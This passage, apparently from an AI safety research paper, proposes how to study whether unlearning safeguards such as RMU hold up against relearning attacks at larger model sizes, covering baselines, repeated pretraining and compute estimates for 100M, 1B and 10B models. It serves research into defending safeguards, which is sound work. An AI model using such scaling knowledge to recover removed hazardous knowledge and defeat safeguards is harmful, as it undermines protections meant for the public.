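For any of these claims, the study should also report tokens, compute and share of pretraining separately, because one can rise while another falls. It should include a model of each size that never had the knowledge, as a baseline. At least at the smaller sizes, it should repeat pretraining as well as the attack.

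The choice of model sizes matters more than the number. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes, with one held back to test the prediction. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1B uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134M. Researchers can therefore do most of their tuning on small models, but they will still need to do some at larger sizes because the best settings can change a lot with size, as they did for RMU.

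A realistic experiment might use 100M and 1B models to predict how much training a 10B model needs to relearn the knowledge that a safeguard targets. At 20 tokens per parameter, training two 10B models, one with the safeguard and one without, would take about $2.4\times10^{22}$ operations. A hundred pairs of 100M models and ten pairs of 1B models would add only 11%. The total is close to the compute for one of the 6.9B models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so a well-funded academic group could probably afford it. The experiment would test extrapolation over a tenfold increase in size, which nobody has yet done for relearning, though a correct prediction at 10B would not prove that the trend continues to a trillion parameters.
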